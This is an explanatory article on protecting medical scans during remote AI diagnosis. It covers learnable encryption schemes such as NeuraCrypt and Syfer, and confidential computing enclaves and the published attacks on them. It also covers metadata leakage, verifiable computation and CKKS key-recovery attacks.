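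The objection is partly right, because the matching does not show that anyone can reconstruct an unknown patient's X-ray from the published data. But the diagnoses are published next to the encodings, so an attacker who has an X-ray labeled with a patient's name and finds its encoding learns what the hospital diagnosed.

Originals are also easy to get. As Carlini and colleagues point out, an attacker could visit the hospital, have a scan taken and ask for a copy. Finding the first matches with only a few dozen originals would be harder than in the challenge, where the set included the original of every encoding. Carlini and colleagues did not test this. But a hospital cannot recall data it has published, so an attack discovered ten years later would expose the same patients.

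The NeuraCrypt team became more cautious in *PEOPL* (Esfahanizadeh, Yala and colleagues, 2023). They acknowledge that the encoding is vulnerable when an attacker has the originals, advise hospitals to leave out any X-ray that is also public, and say the scheme "should not be used in real-world sensitive settings today".

The ideal encoder that NeuraCrypt was meant to approximate also has a problem, because replacing an X-ray with another that has the same diagnosis in effect requires diagnosing it. Carlini and colleagues proved a version of this, showing that anyone with such an encoder and a learning algorithm that works on its output could accurately diagnose other X-rays from one healthy and one diseased example. A hospital with such an encoder would have little need to publish its data for training.

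### If the operator can read the diagnosis

Carlini and colleagues also remark that being able to train a network on the encodings hints that networks can tell them apart. This leads to an argument against many learnable schemes that doesn't require anyone to design an attack:

1. Under semantic security, nobody without the key can tell noticeably better than by guessing which of two equally large images a ciphertext contains, even after obtaining encryptions of other images of their choice.
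2. Suppose that a network without the key can sort new ciphertexts into pneumonia and normal better than chance.
3. An attacker can then choose one X-ray of each kind, have one of them encrypted at random, and run the network on the ciphertext.
4. The network's answer tells the attacker which X-ray it was more often than guessing would, so the scheme is not semantically secure.

For example, if the network flags 90% of encrypted pneumonia cases and 20% of encrypted normal ones, the attacker will be right 85% of the time. The attacker can train the network by collecting public X-rays with known diagnoses and obtaining their encryptions, which the first premise allows.

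The argument proves only that the diagnosis leaks, not the rest of the image. It is a serious objection to using a learnable scheme for remote diagnosis, because the operator would learn every new patient's result, but it is not an objection to using NeuraCrypt to publish labelled data.

The argument does not apply to homomorphic encryption, because the operator never reads the answer. The network's output is also a ciphertext, so nobody can use it to tell pneumonia from normal until the client decrypts it, which makes the second premise false. In two-party computation, the operator has only a random-looking share of each score.

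When a paper claims encrypted diagnosis, it is therefore useful to check who can read the network's output. In *Securing the Classification of COVID-19 in Chest X-ray Images*, Boulila, Ammar and colleagues (2022) encrypted X-rays with the Paillier scheme, which allows additions on ciphertexts, and then trained an ordinary network on the encrypted images. The network sorted them into four classes with 93.3% accuracy, compared with 94.2% for the originals. Always choosing the most common class would have given 39%.

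The small loss of accuracy is a warning about the encryption, although Boulila and colleagues treat it as a sign that the method works. If every encryption uses a fresh random number, Paillier encryption is believed to be semantically secure, and an ordinary network should do no better than chance on the encrypted images. One possible explanation is that the program reused one random number for every pixel. Each shade of grey would then always turn into the same ciphertext, which changes the shades but leaves the outlines of the lungs in place.

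### Accuracy that comes from somewhere else

Even a strong cipher can allow better-than-chance accuracy if its randomness is reused. AES, the most widely used cipher, encrypts 16 bytes at a time. In CBC mode, the program mixes each block of the image with the previous block of ciphertext before encrypting it, and mixes the first block with a random starting value. If the key and starting value never change, two images that begin with the same pixels have ciphertexts that begin with the same blocks. For an X-ray with a black border, the number of matching blocks would show roughly where the border ends.

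*Conformal Prediction for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025) measured how reusing an encryption key affects a simple network's ability to recognise handwritten digits. The network recognised 98.11% of the digits when they were unencrypted, 36.88% when they were encrypted using AES with a fixed key and starting value, and 9.56% when each image had a new key, which is about the 10% expected from guessing.

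Standard checks can miss such a leak. *Empirical Ciphertext Distinguishability Testing of KEMs and Hybrid Encryption via Deep Learning* (2026) tested whether neural networks could distinguish encrypted zeros from encrypted random data. When AES-CBC reused starting values, the best network was right more than 98% of the time. A byte-frequency test did no better than guessing, because each ciphertext looked random on its own. The networks detected that the zeros repeatedly produced the same few ciphertexts.

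File length can also reveal information, and semantic security does not guarantee that it stays hidden. If a hospital compresses X-rays before encrypting them, detailed images produce longer files than smooth ones. Disease can change how much detail an image contains, so an operator might guess some diagnoses from file size alone. Padding every file to the same length removes this clue.

A dataset can also contain artefacts, which are clues to the label that have nothing to do with disease. If the sick patients' X-rays came from one hospital and carry its lettering in a corner, a network can learn to recognise the lettering. Secure encryption hides the lettering too, so if a network can detect it in the ciphertext, the encryption is leaking information. A clue outside the ciphertext, such as a file name or the use of different keys for sick and healthy patients, does not indicate a flaw in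 the cipher.

Researchers must also calculate chance-level accuracy correctly. In the pneumonia benchmark described earlier, a program that always answered "pneumonia" would be right 62.5% of the time.

### A network said to read AES

In July 2025, Al Siam and Shohan of Daffodil International University in Bangladesh posted a framework that appears to contradict all this. *Privacy-Preserving AI for Encrypted Medical Imaging* describes compressing X-rays with JPEG2000, encrypting them with AES-CBC and a unique starting value per image, and diagnosing them with a network called Masked-CNN. It reports an AUROC of 0.894 for encrypted chest X-rays and 0.921 for unencrypted ones. For CT scans of lung nodules, the figures are 0.911 and 0.936.

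If the network's inputs had been real AES-CBC ciphertexts, an AUROC of 0.894 would mean it had broken one of the most thoroughly studied ciphers. Unique starting values rule out the simplest kind of reuse, and file size could hardly separate 14 chest findings so well.

The explanation is in the paper's limitations, where Al Siam and Shohan write that they simulated the encryption workflow and that Masked-CNN does not compute "on true ciphertext". Elsewhere they describe its input as "encrypted or partially masked images", but do not specify how they made the masked versions or how much of each X-ray remained visible. The AUROC of 0.894 therefore measures diagnosis from altered images, not from AES ciphertexts.

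The privacy tests, by contrast, used the ciphertexts. Al Siam and Shohan found almost no structural similarity between the original X-rays and their AES encryptions, as one would expect from AES. But the network achieved its good accuracy on the masked images, not on those encryptions, so the test doesn't show how much an operator could see in the images the network read.

The researchers decrypted images after the diagnosis to compare the predictions. They also simulated the cloud storage, so the experiment does not show where decryption would happen in a real service. Someone with the key would have to make the masked images. If the hospital made them, the operator would see whatever the mask left visible, and AES would protect only the transfer and storage. If the operator made them, it would need the key and could see the whole X-ray.

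### Syfer and other successors

Much of the NeuraCrypt team went on to develop Syfer, a stronger scheme trained to resist matching (Yala, Quach and colleagues, 2022). Syfer alternates random layers, which serve as the key, with trained layers. During training, one network learns to match encodings to their originals while the trained layers learn to make it fail. A second network learns to rebuild the image, which keeps the encoding from destroying the information needed for diagnosis.

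The team measured privacy by showing an attacker 10,000 X-rays and their encodings and counting how many guesses the attacker needed to match one X-ray to its encoding. Random guessing takes about 10,000 guesses. The comparison included DP-Image, which adds random noise to a compressed version of each image to achieve differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the output can depend on any one input.

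| Method | Guesses until first correct pair | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original X-rays | – | 0.86 |
| Syfer's design with all layers random | 1.7 | 0.84 |
| Syfer | 8,476 | 0.78 |
| DP-Image with the most noise tested | 1,379 | 0.53 |

AUROC is 0.08 lower with Syfer than with the original X-rays, while DP-Image is barely better than chance. However, differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn, whereas Syfer's privacy was measured against attack networks that the team trained. Yala and colleagues acknowledge that stronger networks might succeed, and they assume that an attacker cannot have images of their choice encoded.

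When the team published the readable diagnosis with each encoding, as NeuraCrypt does, the attacker needed only 36 to 80 guesses on average. Syfer therefore also swaps the labels at random, so "1" may mean healthy or diseased. This raised the average to 1,697 guesses for consolidation and more for the other three findings. In Syfer's design, the hospital runs the finished network itself. If a remote operator ran it on ordinary patients, they could probably work out which label meant healthy, because it would usually be the more common one.

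Other schemes scramble the pixels directly. Amin, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Driven Secure Data Sharing*, cut brain MRI scans and microscope images of lung and colon tissue into 64 patches. They shuffled the patches, the pixels within each patch and the colour channels, and inverted the values of some pixels. A network reached 94% validation accuracy on the scrambled images.

The scrambling preserves a lot of information. A pixel with a brightness of 100 either stays at 100 or becomes 155, wherever it is moved, so an operator can still count how many pixels in an image fall into each such pair of values. Amin and colleagues tried two simple reconstruction attacks, but both rely on neighbouring pixels being similar, and shuffling disrupts that similarity. Withstanding these attacks is little evidence that the method would withstand ones that use trained networks.

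In *Generative Model-Based Attack on Learnable Image Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning*, MaungMaung and Kiya (2023) scrambled photographs with random keys of their own and trained image generators to produce a plausible original from each scrambled version. The attack works without the victim's key because images scrambled with different keys still have much in common. Against a scheme that shuffles, rotates and inverts blocks, the generated faces often had the right skin colour, beard or glasses.

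Their numerical result is less convincing. A program that checked 40 facial attributes was right 91.71% of the time on the original photographs and 80.49% of the time on the best reconstructions. Many of the attributes, such as baldness, are rare, so always giving the more common answer would also score about 80%. The attack largely failed against two of the four schemes, never recovered an exact image, and used no medical images.

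### What cheap scrambling is good for

The main argument for weaker schemes is that they add almost no computing time. In *Secure-by-Disguise*, Rojas, He and colleagues (2026) tested several on medical images and favoured one called RMT, which multiplies each small block of pixels by a secret matrix. Scrambling took 4 to 74 milliseconds per image, depending on the block size, and training on scrambled images took about as many rounds as training on the originals. On microscope images of breast tissue, RMT lowered the F1 score by about 10%.

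Scrambling reduced accuracy much more when the network had to outline something. The overlap between the network's outline and the correct one fell from 0.92 to 0.48 for polyps in colonoscopy images, and from 0.87 to about 0.68 for wounds in photographs. Rojas and colleagues conclude that such schemes may suit screening and sorting but not radiotherapy planning.

They also report that RMT resisted an attacker who had up to 100 originals with their scrambled versions. This is hard to reconcile with the mathematics. With blocks of 2 by 2 colour pixels, each secret matrix acts on at most 12 numbers, so without added noise, a dozen suitable pairs should be enough to solve for it. Yet in their test on breast images, the attack did worse with more pairs, which suggests a problem with the attack. Rojas and colleagues call for this result to be investigated further.

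RMT has a more basic weakness. Its matrices are orthogonal, so they rotate a list of numbers without changing the sum of their squares. The pair (3, 4) might become (5, 0) or (−4, 3), but the squares always add up to 25. An operator could therefore calculate the sum for every block without the key. If the hospital had added no noise and left the blocks in order, the sums would form a half-resolution picture of the original's brightness.

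Even so, scrambling can protect against casual viewing. A technician who opens a folder of scrambled X-rays sees only noise, as does someone who receives one by mistake, and most of these people will never write a program to recover the images. For a hospital that already trusts its operator and has a contract with it, that protection is worth the few milliseconds it adds per image. The hospital should still treat the scrambled files as patient data, with the same limits on access and storage as the originals.

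## Confidential computing: decrypting scans only inside protected hardware

In confidential computing, the hospital sends the scan under ordinary strong encryption, and the operator's server decrypts it inside an area of memory that the rest of the machine is not supposed to be able to read. An unmodified network then analyses the original image, rather than encrypted or scrambled pixels, at close to normal speed. But readable pixels exist on the operator's machine during the analysis. Their secrecy depends on the chip's maker, the software inside the protected area and the physical security of the server, rather than on a hard mathematical problem.

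### How the hospital decides to release the key

The protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, usually contains a whole virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). AMD sells this protection as SEV-SNP and Intel as TDX. A cloud server runs many virtual machines under a control program, the hypervisor, which can normally read all their memory.

IMDA's *Secure AI Inferencing*, a case study from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how a hospital can use such a server without trusting the hypervisor. Together with what the hardware does, the steps are:

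1. The processor encrypts the protected area's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so the hypervisor finds only ciphertext there.
2. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware calculates a measurement, a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Changing one byte of the software changes the fingerprint.
3. The virtual machine creates a public key, which encrypts, and a private key, which decrypts. The hardware signs an attestation report that contains the measurement and a fingerprint of the public key.
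4. The hospital checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the measurement with that of the software it approved. It also checks that the public key it received matches the fingerprint.
5. The hospital encrypts the image with a new data key, encrypts the data key with the public key, and sends both.
6. The virtual machine uses its private key to recover the data key, decrypts the image and runs the network.
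7. It encrypts the result with the data key and returns it.

The report has to include the public key's fingerprint because the operator carries the messages. Otherwise the operator could send its own public key with a genuine report, and the hospital would unknowingly give the operator the data key.

A graphics processor needs its own protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's chips start in a confidential mode and encrypt the connection to the main processor. The graphics processor supplies a second attestation report and releases its session keys only after both reports pass the check.

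| Key | Where it is | What someone who stole it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Data key | Hospital and protected area | Read the images and results encrypted with it |
| Private key | Protected area | Recover the data key |
| Memory key | Processor | Read everything in the protected area |
| Attestation key | Processor | Make any software pass as the approved version |

The last key is the most valuable because a thief could use it to deceive even hospitals that never sent anything to the machine it was stolen from.

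A valid attestation report shows which software the server loaded, but not whether that software is safe. If the approved program copies scans to an unprotected log, the hardware will still run it. Someone the hospital trusts therefore has to inspect the program before the hospital approves its measurement.

### Pathology slides at Singapore General Hospital

The best-documented use of confidential computing for medical images is a trial at Singapore General Hospital, with technology from the public research agency A*STAR. The images are microscope scans of tissue slides, typically 80,000 by 60,000 pixels.

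Hospitals usually analyse such slides on workstations with no network connection, according to *Privacy-Enhancing AI-based Whole Slide Image Analysis* (2025), the project's conference abstract. A technician copies each slide to a portable drive and carries it to the workstation, which takes about 7 minutes to cut the slide into small patches and 20 minutes to run the network. The target is 50 cases a day, but at that rate 50 slides would take over 22 hours, not counting the time spent carrying them.

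In the trial, a computer at the hospital cuts the slide image into patches, encrypts them and sends them to the cloud. Inside the protected area, one network (a Swin-v2 transformer) classifies each patch, and a second combines the results for the whole slide. The hospital gets back a table of probabilities and an image showing the 50 patches that the model most strongly linked to each condition.

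A*STAR's poster reports a test in which five slides of 1.5 gigabytes each were analyzed at the same time in five virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP. The analysis took 16 minutes and 50 seconds per slide on average and cost $0.214 on Google's cloud. Preparing the patches took 4 minutes and 21 seconds, and encrypting and sending them took another 23 seconds.

A*STAR expects ten protected machines to comfortably exceed the daily target. But if the preparation times are for one slide, a single hospital computer could prepare only about 13 slides an hour, while ten cloud machines could analyse about 36. It would prepare 50 slides in four hours, but a case often has several slides.

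IMDA reports that the protection made the analysis take about 10% longer. If the same figure applies to A*STAR's test, the protection added about a minute and a half per slide. One encrypting computer and one protected machine together cost around 4,000 Singapore dollars a month. The hospital judged that the extra capacity outweighed the delay and expense, but its management was still deciding whether to expand the system.

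Neither IMDA nor A*STAR reports how accurate the diagnoses were. The protected machine runs an ordinary neural network on the decrypted patches, so its outputs should match those of an unprotected run, but no comparison from the trial has been published.

A*STAR supplied both the cloud software and the hospital software that checks it, but a hospital worried about its supplier would want to run its own check. In guidance on the trial, dated 7 July in PDPC's *Applicability of PDPA Data Protection Provisions* (2026), Singapore's data protection regulator recommended giving the hospital a readable attestation report and the evidence to verify it independently. The regulator also advised encrypting the stored model weights instead of keeping them in plain text, so the trial apparently protected the hospital's images better than the model.

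The encrypted patches also kept their slide identifiers, which include a case number. The cloud host cannot look up the patient, but it could use the identifiers to tell which slides belong to the same case.

Other medical examples come mostly from companies that sell the technology. Intel's *Accelerating Development of Clinical AI Algorithms* describes how the company BeeKeeperAI used Intel hardware to validate three clinical models, including one for diabetic eye disease. As in the two-party X-ray study, the purpose was to test models on hospital data rather than to diagnose patients awaiting results.

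The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry group, credits confidential computing with helping researchers improve brain tumour detection by 33%. That project trained a model across several hospitals. Protected hardware may have persuaded the hospitals to take part, but it doesn't make a model better at finding tumours.

### Room for much larger models

Confidential computing can run networks far larger than the image networks researchers have run under cryptographic protection. Google's MedGemma, a family of openly available models that interpret medical images, has versions with 4 billion and 27 billion weights, about 570 and 3,900 times as many as the chest X-ray model that Soin and colleagues ran under two-party computation. Developers of the largest general-purpose models that accept images generally don't publish how large those models are.

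The first three rows of the table recall results from Kim and colleagues, Soin and colleagues, and Jayashankar and colleagues.

| Protection | Network | Weights | Time compared with an unprotected run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKKS | ResNet20 (X-rays) | 0.3 million | 12,300 times |
| Two-party computation | DenseNet-121 (X-rays) | 7 million | 3,000 times |
| CKKS, eight graphics processors | Llama3-8B (text) | 8 billion | About 2,000 times, compared with one graphics processor |
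| Confidential computing, ordinary processors | Swin-v2 and a second network (pathology) | Not reported | 1.1 times |
| Confidential computing, one graphics processor | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B (text) | 7 and 30 billion | 1.13 to 1.25 times |

The last row comes from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), which found that a busy server handled 11.5% to 20.2% less work in confidential mode. An operator would need 13% to 25% more machines to handle the same work. The larger model also reached its maximum load sooner in confidential mode.

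The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports better results, with an overhead of less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. It attributes the overhead to the encrypted connection between the main processor and the graphics processor. A larger model spends more of its time calculating, so a slower connection matters less.

These benchmarks all used language models. A small image network does little calculation for each pixel it receives, so the encrypted connection could slow it by a larger percentage. That would still be tiny compared with a slowdown of thousands of times.

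The difference is especially clear for pathology slides. The encrypted tissue analysis in *privateST* took 730 seconds and up to 432 gigabytes of memory for one patch shrunk from 224 by 224 pixels. A slide of the size used in Singapore contains about 96,000 patches of that original size. If nine-tenths were blank and could be skipped, the rest would take 81 days on the same machine. The Singapore trial took 17 minutes per slide, though it used different networks and patches.

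Confidential computing used to be much slower. *Privacy-Preserving Inference in Machine Learning Services Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2019) used the example of a service that classifies patients' images inside SGX, an older Intel technology. It put the slowdown at roughly 10 to 100 times. Protection built into graphics processors has since removed most of that delay.

### What TEE.fail broke

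In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that reads the data passing between a server's processor and its memory. The attacker inserts a small board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot. The equipment cost less than $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025). The attacker must also control the core of the server's operating system, and the attack takes about three minutes (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*).

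The data on that connection is encrypted, but the encryption is not randomised as semantic security requires, so the same value at the same memory address always produces the same ciphertext. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes how the researchers used these repetitions to build a dictionary that translates ciphertexts back into plaintexts, which works for data with few possible values.

The researchers used the attack to extract cryptographic keys, including attestation keys from fully updated machines. An operator with such a key could sign a report for an unprotected computer. The report would pass the hospital's check, and the hospital would release the data key. The researchers also used stolen keys to defeat NVIDIA's attestation, so a weakness in the main processor undermined the graphics processor's protection.

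Intel repeated that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection, so it did not treat this as a flaw to fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any mitigation.

Intel and AMD do not promise that an enclave protects data from physical attacks, but hospitals could easily get the impression that it does. *Securing Generative AI in Healthcare* (2025), a proposal that appeared the following month, describes data in an enclave as inaccessible even to "physical hardware attacks".

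### New attacks in 2026

Physical attacks became cheaper and more powerful in September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer, built from $159 worth of parts, that blocks some of the processor's writes to memory. An attacker who controls the server's software needs only one short visit to install the interposer and can carry out the rest of the attack through software.

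DDRop exploits the lack of freshness, a guarantee that the data the processor reads from memory is the latest version. If the interposer blocks an update, the old ciphertext stays in place and still decrypts correctly, so the processor can't detect that it is out of date. A month earlier, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* had listed replay of old data among the kinds of tampering that the hardware detects.

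On Intel's TDX, the team read the memory of another protected virtual machine and got a malicious virtual machine to pass attestation as trusted software. An optional, stricter mode of TDX prevents the memory reads but not the forged attestation. DDRop can also interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD's SEV-SNP, but the team reports forged attestation only for Intel.

Some of the 2026 attacks don't require adding hardware to the memory. *Mior* (2026) presents a software-only attack on SEV-SNP that can read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. The attacker disrupts the processor's start-up so that part of its memory protection stays off. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that reading and changing the memory worked in all 1,000 attempts. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the start-up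 firmware, as well as a device such as a graphics card, which an AI server is likely to contain.

Skyfall, another attack on SEV-SNP, requires only control of the hypervisor. It recovers data that a protected virtual machine leaves behind in the processor, and researchers used it to obtain a disk-encryption key from a test machine.

AMD responded differently to these attacks than to TEE.fail, because SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand hostile hypervisors and firmware. It prepared fixes dated August 2026 and planned to send the final firmware to server makers in November for Skyfall and December for Mior. Each operator then has to install the updates.

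The Singapore trial relied on SEV-SNP. The Mior team tested only AMD's newer Zen 5 processors but considers Zen 4, which A*STAR's test server used, potentially affected. A hospital using a similar system should withhold its key from any server without the fixes.

A hostile host can also learn about private data by observing which parts of memory a program uses. In the TDXRay attack on Intel's TDX, researchers used such patterns to infer people's questions to a language model. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) recommends writing the protected software so that its memory use doesn't depend on secret data. Many image networks come close to this because they apply the same weights in the same order to every image. But if a program skips blank patches, its memory use depends on the image and could reveal how much of a slide contains tissue.

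### When the operator owns the machine

Whether confidential computing protects a scan from the operator depends largely on who has physical access to the server. If a diagnostic company rents machines from a large cloud provider, its own staff normally can't open them to install an interposer. Attestation stops the company from quietly replacing the approved software with a version that saves the images. The hospital therefore doesn't have to trust the diagnostic company with readable scans, though it still has to trust the cloud provider.

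If the diagnostic company owns the servers, the protection is much weaker. The company controls the hypervisor and the firmware, and it can install an interposer in its own building without anyone outside noticing. Security updates don't solve this, because the manufacturers exclude physical attacks from their guarantees. The hospital then relies mainly on the company's honesty, its contract and outside inspections of the server room.

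A rented server in a well-guarded building may not be enough, because the hospital also has to know that it is connected to that server. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found a way for an attacker to divert a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one without the client noticing. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. The weakness is that attestation identifies the software but not the location of the machine. IMDA's account of the Singapore design also describes no location check.

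Confidential computing is still a large improvement over an ordinary remote service. It better protects scans from outsiders who break into the cloud system and from administrators who can log in but can't enter the server room. The danger comes from people who can get to the hardware. De Meulemeester and colleagues list data-centre insiders, people who tamper with the hardware during delivery, and authorities that compel access to it.

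With homomorphic encryption, by contrast, the secret key never leaves the hospital, so the operator cannot find it even by inspecting every component of its own server.

A hospital could also keep a protected server in its own building, so that it controls physical access and the scans stay on site. But the hospital could then use the same physical attacks to extract the weights of the vendor's model.

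## What can leak or go wrong while the scan stays encrypted

Even if the secret key never leaves the hospital, the operator of an encrypted service learns who sent a scan, when, and which model they requested. A dishonest operator could also return a wrong result, or try to work out the key from the hospital's reactions. Encrypting new scans does little to protect the patients whose data trained the model, or the vendor that wants to keep the model secret.

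### What the operator sees without any pixels

The operator must know which account to bill and which model to run, so its logs contain the account, the time, the chosen model and the number of ciphertexts. That number often reveals the type of examination too, because a CT study of 300 slices normally produces far more ciphertexts than one X-ray.

Suppose an oncology clinic sends an encrypted MRI scan to a model that measures brain tumours. Doctors rarely order that measurement unless they know of a tumour or strongly suspect one. If 80% of the patients whose scans the clinic sends to this model have a tumour, the model's operator can be 80% sure, without decrypting anything, that this patient has one. Semantic security still holds, because it covers only the contents of the ciphertext.

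The log doesn't contain the patient's name, but phone location data or a colleague's knowledge of the appointment could reveal it. If the clinic uses a separate key for each patient, the operator can also link one patient's visits, because it needs that patient's evaluation keys to process each scan. A scan every eight weeks would suggest that the patient is having treatment.

Using one model after another can reveal a result. If a hospital sends every chest CT to a nodule detector, but sends only the positive ones to a second model that estimates cancer risk, the operator can infer from the second request that the first model found a nodule.

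A hospital can hide some of this by sending scans in batches at fixed times, although an urgent scan can't wait for the next batch. It can add dummy scans, which the operator can't tell from real ones. It could also run every model on every scan, but five networks as slow as the encrypted ResNet20 would take more than six minutes per X-ray. If many hospitals shared a gateway, the operator wouldn't know which of them sent a scan, but the gateway's owner still would.

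### A wrong answer that decrypts perfectly

A malicious operator can ignore the scan. In the small CKKS example with the secret 123, the pair (0, 500) decrypts to 5 whatever the secret is, because zero times any secret is zero. If 5 means "no finding", the operator can send that pair to every hospital. A hospital might notice the zero, but many systems also have a public encryption key, which the operator can use to add a fresh encryption of zero and make the result look like any other ciphertext.

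A more likely motive is to save money by running a smaller network than the one the hospital paid for. An honest operator could also load an outdated version by mistake. *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi, 2023) traces the problem to the property that makes homomorphic encryption useful, since anyone who can compute on a ciphertext can also alter it.

Unencrypted services have the same weakness. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that someone using a language model on a company's server can't tell which model wrote the answer.

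Hospitals could spot-check the operator by mixing test scans in with their patients' scans. An independent laboratory could supply the test scans and the exact scores the approved model gives them. The operator can't tell which scans are tests, so it can't use the approved model only for those. If it used a different network for one request in ten, a hospital using 50 test scans would catch it 99.5% of the time. But spot checks would probably miss a single wrong result for one patient.

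### Proving that the right model ran

Verifiable computation would let the hospital check every result. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights. It then sends each result with a proof that those weights produced it from the hospital's input. Checking the proof should take much less work than repeating the calculation.

Many of these systems rewrite the calculation as polynomials. A certain polynomial is zero everywhere exactly when the operator did every step correctly. A polynomial of degree 1,000 that isn't zero everywhere equals zero at no more than 1,000 points. If the hospital tests it at a point chosen at random from a trillion, a cheating operator has at most one chance in a billion of passing. The operator has to commit to its polynomials before it learns the point, or it could choose ones that are zero there.

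Proofs that an unencrypted model ran correctly have become affordable for some purposes. Solberg's system took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor to prove that a language model with 32 billion weights had processed 4,096 tokens correctly. Its proofs generally took 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation itself, and each cost about 6 cents. But the proofs reveal a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model. He also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights and works on a model with 400 billion of them, though by default each proof checks only one token.

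Proving that a calculation was done correctly is much harder when the data is encrypted. Cascudo, Costache and colleagues explain in *Batch, Pack, and Prove* (2026) that one CKKS polynomial can take up 100 to 600 kilobytes, so the calculation to prove is far larger than it would be on the original image. Steps that control the noise, such as rescaling, also involve rounding, which is hard to express with polynomials.

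Their system takes minutes on a single processor thread to prove that a small network with 48 to 192 ciphertext multiplications was computed correctly, although part of that time is an estimate. An earlier system by some of the same researchers needed an estimated 25 seconds on 48 threads for one multiplication. These small networks have at most two ciphertext multiplications in a row, whereas the encrypted ResNet20 for chest X-rays has 19 squarings in a row. Verified and encrypted diagnosis with a network of that size is still some way off.

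### Learning the key from the hospital's reactions

A malicious operator can also use altered results to attack the key. Suppose the hospital's software accepts results between 0 and 10 and automatically requests a new calculation for any result outside that range. The operator has the ciphertext (2000, 6134), which decrypts to 3.02, and wants to know whether the secret is 123. The operator adds 1,000 to the first number and 1,000 times the guess to the second.

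| Guess | Altered ciphertext | Decrypted by the hospital | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 (right) | (3000, 9050) | 3.02 | Accepts |
| 124 (wrong) | (3000, 43) | 13.02 | Asks again |

The two changes cancel out only if the guess is right. The operator never sees the decrypted value, but the hospital's reaction is enough.

Guessing a whole key this way would take far too long, because a real key has thousands of coefficients. In *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity*, Bian, Choe and colleagues (2026) found a way to test the coefficients one at a time. Each is −1, 0 or 1, so one altered result shows whether it is zero and, if not, another shows its sign. The attack recovered every key in their tests and needed about 109,000 reactions for keys with 65,536 coefficients. When only 128 of the coefficients were nonzero, about 1,800 reactions were enough,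 because the operator could test many coefficients together and work out the signs by itself.

A hospital that analyses 200 X-rays a day would produce 1,800 reactions in nine days and 109,000 in about a year and a half. With the recovered key, the operator could read every scan the hospital had encrypted under it.

For this attack, the operator needs the public key, the rotation keys for a step that CKKS systems commonly use in bootstrapping, and a way to see whether the hospital accepts each result. It can hide a test of one secret-key coefficient inside a genuine result, which stays valid if the coefficient is zero. But about two-thirds of the coefficients in an ordinary key are not zero, and each of those would cause a rejection, so the hospital should notice that most of its results fail.

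The simplest precaution is to stop the software from requesting a new calculation automatically. The hospital can also replace its keys before the operator has seen enough reactions, although in the pneumonia benchmark this would require uploading another 23 gigabytes.

### Sharing a decrypted result

With CKKS, even an operator that follows the protocol can find the key if the hospital shares its decrypted results. The noise in a ciphertext hides the key, but the decrypted result contains that noise. Someone who has the ciphertext (2000, 6134) and the result 3.02 can subtract 302 from 6,134 to get the exact mask, then find the key with one division. If the hospital shares only the rounded value, 3, the same calculation gives the wrong key, 8,699.

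Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, showed that the attack works on full-size keys. They attacked the main open-source CKKS libraries with keys of 65,536 coefficients, using ordinary calculations such as variance. The attack failed only at some extreme settings. Each run took at most about a minute, mostly spent creating the keys and doing the encrypted calculation.

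CKKS is still semantically secure, because that definition doesn't give the attacker any decrypted results. Seeing those results wouldn't help against an exact scheme such as BFV, since an attacker who knows the input and the calculation can already work out the exact answer. With CKKS, however, the decrypted answer also contains the error.

The usual remedy, noise flooding, is to add enough fresh random noise to a result before sharing it to hide the original error. In *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption using Differential Privacy*, Li, Micciancio and colleagues proved that this works and that much less noise would not be enough. The method adds about 45 to 75 bits of noise, depending on how strict the security requirement is. The pneumonia benchmark used a scale of 2⁴⁷, so 45 bits of noise would leave at most two bits for the answer. To share such results, a hospital would need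 a larger scale, which leaves room for fewer multiplications.

The more results a hospital shares, the more noise each one needs. *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026) shows that the noise needs to grow only in proportion to the square root of the number of results, not the number itself. For 10,000 results, that saves between six and seven bits of precision.

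Software can still add too little noise. Guo, Nabokov and colleagues (2024) recovered a key from a single shared result in OpenFHE, a widely used library that had adopted the remedy (*Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures*). OpenFHE had estimated the original error for typical data, and the researchers chose data that produced a larger error. OpenFHE's default protection is lighter. According to the library's *Security Notes for Homomorphic Encryption*, the default should stop passive attacks but doesn't meet the stricter definition of security that Li and Micciancio proposed.

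In a normal diagnostic service, the hospital decrypts and uses the scores without sharing them with the operator. OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* limits the problem to results that someone publishes or gives to a person they don't fully trust. For example, a group of data owners might encrypt their records under a common key. If one of them receives the unprotected result, it may be able to decrypt everyone else's records.

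A hospital could still share a result by accident, for instance by sending the operator a list of scores when reporting a fault. It should send only the finding, or a score rounded to two decimals. Either gives an attacker far less than the 32,768 unrounded values in each result from Li and Micciancio's tests.

### The patients whose scans trained the model

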